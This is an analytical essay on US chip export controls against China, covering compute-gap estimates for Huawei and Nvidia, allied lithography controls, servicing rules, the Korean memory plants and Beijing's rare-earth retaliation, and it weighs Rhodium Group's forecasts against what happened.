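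Epoch AI compares companies' chip production by converting it into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Software probably makes the real gap wider. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete the run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

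If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's 2026 output of computing power would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI attributes this gap to Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM and getting 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, it expects Nvidia's lead in HBM to fall to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 times as its chips improve, which still leaves a gap of about 100 times. More memory will help Huawei a lot, but it won't be enough to close the gap while SMIC is stuck near 7nm.

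Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 processors, and it uses 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing power. Rhodium projects that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, so even with these less efficient systems it would have more power than its chips could use.

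Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, provides a check on these estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat they could remove, and inferred that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI hardware. It then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales over time. The three buildings in operation held about 113,000 Ascends, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

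That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison covers single sites, so it could understate China's total computing power if Chinese companies spread their chips over many smaller data centres or rent chips abroad.

### How large is the compute gap?

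Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on December 2, 2026, compares the total computing power installed in the United States with the total that Chinese firms can use anywhere in the world. The gap is much smaller than in Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, because Chinese firms can also use American chips that they have imported, smuggled or rented over the years.

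Goujon and Reynolds worked through two policies. Under a "transactional" one, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American computing power, but only through large US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the United States blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each policy has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production:

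| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese expansion | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x (instead of 6x) | 17x | 5x |

Goujon and Reynolds think a muddle between the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

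Rhodium itself came to doubt that the controls were working as intended. In December 2024 it wrote that they had so far accelerated China's campaign to replace foreign chip technology, which it called an "uncomfortable truth." A few months later, Rhodium's *Silent Saboteurs* listed five assumptions in US policy that might fail, including the idea that controls would throttle Chinese chip production. When foreign suppliers have to leave, Chinese customers must buy from Chinese companies, which can spend the revenue on improving their technology. James describes SMIC as having a captive AI market for this reason. Hale (2026) reported similar findings for the technology site TechRadar in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*.

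The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls protect a lead Huawei has almost no chance of closing. It claims that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The paper's estimate for imports is better supported. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and three million is over three times Huawei's 2026 output in H100 terms.

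The two claims can both be true because they are about different quantities. Suppose China uses 100 units of computing power and makes 10 of them. If controls cut its imports from 90 to 10 and its own output grows to 40, its self-reliance rises from 10% to 80% while its total computing power falls from 100 units to 50. Writing for CSIS, Wessner (2026) takes roughly this view in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead.

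Neither side can observe what China would have done without the controls. Sales at SMIC and YMTC might have risen anyway, since Beijing had set targets for replacing foreign technology years earlier and AI has raised demand for chips everywhere. Nvidia was already far ahead of Huawei in 2022, so its lead today doesn't prove that the controls preserved it.

Companies' responses to losing their first choice under the rules are better evidence. Huawei put slower memory in half its accelerators, and Chinese buyers paid smugglers for Nvidia chips. They would have been unlikely to do so if Chinese products were good substitutes, so the controls very probably reduced the computing power available to China in the short run. Similarly, YMTC turned to local toolmakers after its listing, which supports the opposing view, although the company had started removing American technology in 2019. None of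 this evidence shows how large either effect was.

In Rhodium's scenarios, the benefit of strict enforcement depends on whether it speeds up the expansion of China's chip production. If production would expand equally fast under either policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a wider gap in 2030, 17x instead of 5x if the expansion is weak and 5x instead of 3x if it is strong. But if strict enforcement turns a weak expansion into a strong one, the gap in 2030 is 5x under both policies, and the United States gains only a larger lead in the years before.

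## Did allies and Beijing respond as Rhodium expected?

A few weeks before the October 2022 rules, Rhodium Group listed in *Running Target* four untested assumptions behind the White House's strategy:

1. China would mostly absorb the blows while struggling to innovate around the controls.
2. Foreign partners would adopt similar controls rather than fall foul of American ones.
3. Technology companies in friendly countries would not strip American content out of their products.
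4. A more hawkish administration would not later use the new regulatory tools for something more extreme.

The first assumption was partly wrong from the start, because Chinese chipmakers found ways around some of the controls. Its other part, that China would not retaliate strongly, took longer to test. In *Freeze-in-Place*, Rhodium made forecasts based on its doubts about these assumptions.

### Allied controls

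Rhodium Group expected Washington to press its allies to adopt their own controls and, if they were slow, to apply American law to those allies' companies. It thought Japan would be easier to align than the European Union. It noted that partners usually control a product regardless of destination, so they might be reluctant to adopt rules aimed at one country.

In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking tools but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of tool in July, and Dutch controls on advanced DUV machines took effect in September. Neither government named China in its rules. The second assumption therefore held up well in the first year. Japan moved first, as Rhodium expected, but by only two months.

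The Dutch and American governments disagreed about which DUV machines to restrict. Multi-patterning works only if each pass lines up with the one before. Overlay accuracy measures how precisely a machine can position the wafer, so a smaller number is better. The Dutch required a licence for immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV, with an overlay accuracy of 1.5nm or less. In October 2023 BIS extended its own limit to 2.4nm, which brought in two older ASML models, as a comparison by Goujon and Kleinhans shows:

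| ASML machine | Released | Overlay accuracy (at most) | Dutch controls, 2023 | US controls, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2013 | 2.5nm | No | No |
| NXT:1970Ci | 2013 | 2.0nm | No | Yes |
| NXT:1980Di | 2015 | 1.6nm | No | Yes |
| NXT:2000i | 2018 | 1.4nm | Yes | Yes |
| NXT:2050i | 2020 | 1.0nm | Yes | Yes |
| NXT:2100i | 2022 | 0.9nm | Yes | Yes |

Goujon and Kleinhans thought the two governments might well agree on what SMIC could do with DUV machines, but Washington was willing to go further to slow the company down.

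BIS also gave itself a way to enforce its limit on the Dutch company ASML. Foreign-made equipment normally falls under US export law only if American content exceeds a certain share of its value. BIS cut that share to zero for these lithography machines and claimed authority even over machines with no American content. It exempted countries with equivalent controls, so the Dutch government could either adopt the American limit or let Washington regulate ASML's exports. Rhodium had forecast this kind of pressure, and it worked. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought the two older models under its own licensing.

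The zero threshold also affects the third assumption, because under this rule a toolmaker would gain nothing by replacing American parts to escape US jurisdiction. ASML would find them hard to replace in any case, since the lasers for its machines come from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. In December 2024 BIS extended the approach to a much wider range of tools, claiming authority over foreign-made equipment that contains even one American chip. There is little public evidence that the leading Dutch or Japanese toolmakers have designed American technology out of their products, and these rules removed much of the incentive to try.

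The December 2024 rules treated countries according to how closely they had aligned with US controls. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany were exempt, although Germany, home to the ASML suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf, had so far resisted adopting similar controls. Toolmakers in South Korea and Singapore needed US licences until their governments imposed equivalent controls. Rhodium Group warned that BIS could withdraw Germany's exemption if Berlin did not adopt such controls, and expected Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their own rules quietly.

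Congress is now considering a tougher approach, the bipartisan MATCH Act, which would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on China. Lawmakers are negotiating whether to attach it to the annual defence policy bill, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to that country's equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). At present the department's export control bureau, BIS, can choose to exempt an ally.

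The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands would "not simply be told what to do". He said his government will ask the US administration not to enforce the US chip export control bill if it passes. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on Politico.

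Rhodium was right to expect more resistance from Europe, but its comparison between Japan and the EU overlooked that each EU country decides its own export controls, and that for lithography only the Dutch decision mattered much. The Netherlands complained but complied for three years before the present dispute.

The fourth assumption failed sooner than Rhodium had feared, because the Biden administration itself pushed the tools much further in 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration loosened controls by licensing Nvidia's H200 for China in January 2026, but it also tightened the chip rules in November. The most aggressive proposal for allies has come from Congress.

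### Engineers and servicing

The US persons rule had an immediate effect inside Chinese fabs. Rhodium Group wrote in *Silent Saboteurs* that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA had to withdraw the engineers who serviced their machines on advanced production lines. Their foreign competitors had to withdraw only the engineers who were US persons.

The rule also caused problems for companies Washington did not mean to hurt. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC rushed overnight to get licences for their plants in China, and companies in other industries checked how badly a similar rule would affect them. Rhodium had warned in *Freeze-in-Place* that foreign firms might look for alternatives to American staff. A year later, BIS created exemptions for partner countries, which Goujon and Kleinhans described as an attempt to stop the rule from making American employees a liability.

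The larger problem was that Chinese fabs kept much of their foreign support. By February 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had extended their controls to spare parts and upgrades, but they still allowed their companies to service machines already installed in China. Rhodium Group said the American strategy was "flawed" as long as this gap remained.

Rhodium reasoned that engineers can reduce the defects that multi-patterning causes with practice, as long as the machines keep running. It cited a *Financial Times* report that SMIC had raised the yield on its production line for Huawei's AI chips from 20% to 40% in about a year. The controls were supposed to delay China's progress in chipmaking, and SMIC shortened that delay each month it improved its process with help from foreign toolmakers.

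The foreign toolmakers replied that the servicing would continue even if their engineers left. Chinese engineers had trained on the machines, and Chinese toolmakers were already eager to hire them. These engineers would take over the servicing, and China would become independent of foreign suppliers sooner. The foreign toolmakers would also no longer see what Chinese fabs were doing with the equipment.

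The companies had a commercial interest in this argument, but the American withdrawal gives it some support. SMIC's advanced lines kept improving after Applied, Lam and KLA pulled out their engineers, even though fabs rely heavily on American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. Either Chinese engineers learned to maintain those machines or the fabs found help elsewhere. BIS worried about the second possibility, and its December 2024 rules were partly meant to stop American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese fabs through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, where managers who were not US persons made the decisions.

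Lithography may turn out differently from etching, because Chinese lithography suppliers are much weaker and ASML's engineers would be harder to replace. Nobody has tested this, because ASML's engineers were able to stay. The MATCH Act would cover servicing as well as sales, so it would test both arguments if it passed and Washington enforced it.

### The Korean plants and outbound investment

Rhodium had warned that Washington might tighten the rules for foreign-owned fabs in China, but at first Washington loosened them. In October 2023 BIS replaced the one-year licences for Samsung and SK Hynix with open-ended authorisations to receive American equipment.

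The Trump administration revoked these in 2025, calling them a "Biden-era loophole". It introduced annual licences that limit how much equipment suppliers may ship, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report. The Commerce Department said it did not intend to license upgrades.

Rhodium's forecast was therefore right about the direction but took three years to come true. The current policy still lets suppliers help keep the plants running, so it is not a complete ban. The term "freeze in place" arguably describes this treatment of the Korean plants better than it describes the 2022 rules for Chinese fabs, which restricted even maintenance.

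SK Hynix has tried to negotiate permission to expand production at its NAND factory in Dalian, which it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. It wanted the expansion to help pay for two NAND plants in New York State, on which its American subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August 2026, but in October Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to China to upgrade or expand capacity.

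On December 4, Solidigm dropped the New York plan. The licences had still not been granted, and a source also blamed a weaker NAND market, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). Rhodium had suggested in 2022 that memory makers' investment outside China could make up for American toolmakers' lost sales in China. In this case the company needed revenue from China to pay for the investment elsewhere, so restricting that revenue put the investment at risk.

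Samsung and SK Hynix, however, were still investing in China in August 2026. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026), in the trade publication DIGITIMES, reported that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 to upgrade existing lines. Less predictable access to Western tools may even be a reason to buy them sooner.

SK Hynix also needed the Treasury Department to waive its restrictions on outbound investment before it could buy the tools for Dalian. Rhodium had also forecast these restrictions, writing in October 2022 that the White House was about to create a Treasury-run system for screening and possibly blocking American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. President Biden ordered one in August 2023, covering semiconductors, AI and quantum computing. It did not cover biomanufacturing or batteries, which Rhodium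 had mentioned as possible additions.

The forecast was correct but fairly safe, because the news site Semafor had already reported in September 2022 that the White House was preparing such an order and hoped to issue it before that year's midterm elections.

### Beijing's retaliation

*Freeze-in-Place* said Beijing had "few retaliatory options" because China depended on American technology and foreign investment and its economy was struggling. Beijing could restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. But Rhodium Group argued that this would hurt Chinese exporters and drive customers to other suppliers, just as Europe was reducing its dependence on Russian energy. It expected Beijing to respond in small steps, such as obstructing mergers, pressuring American companies in China and replacing their products with Chinese ones.

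China's actions in 2023 fitted this forecast well. In May it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker. In August it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and it later added graphite, which battery makers need. Intel dropped its purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower that August because Chinese regulators had not approved it in time. In November, Goujon and Kleinhans judged that Chinese retaliation had done little to soften American controls and had strengthened other countries' efforts to depend less on China.

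China responded faster and more harshly to the December 2024 rules. Within a day, it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It had also given itself powers, closely modelled on the American rules, over foreign-made goods containing Chinese materials. Within a week, it opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia over an acquisition it had approved in 2020. Nvidia could be fined up to half of one year's revenue, or $13.5 billion.

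Rhodium Group now wrote that China had "significant leverage" in critical minerals, because the United States and its partners would need time to develop other sources. It still doubted that Beijing would use its powers fully. Chinese AI companies needed Nvidia's chips, and foreign governments were unlikely to let Chinese officials inspect factories abroad.

Beijing went much further in 2025. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some American and European carmakers soon had to stop production for lack of parts. In May Washington restricted sales to China of chip design software, which Rhodium had identified as a chokepoint in 2022. Washington lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal under which China would approve rare-earth exports again.

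In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which applied even to some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce a few weeks later. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. This was the second time Washington had given up export controls in return for access to rare earths.

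China was retaliating mainly against tariffs in April, so the episode is weaker evidence of how Beijing would have answered chip controls alone. But it shows that *Freeze-in-Place* underestimated what China could do. Rhodium was probably right that restrictions would encourage buyers to find other suppliers, but building mines and refineries takes years, while a car factory can run out of magnets in weeks. The same problem appeared in Rhodium's own comparison with Russian energy, where Europe suffered a severe price shock while it looked for replacements.

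Rhodium's view has changed accordingly. In 2022 it listed China's economic weakness and dependence on American technology among the reasons Washington felt able to press ahead. In December 2026 it gave "concerns over Chinese retaliation" as one of two reasons Washington was unlikely to commit fully to either strict enforcement or a more transactional policy. Those concerns did not stop BIS from issuing its November 2026 rule on AI chips and remote computing only days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen.
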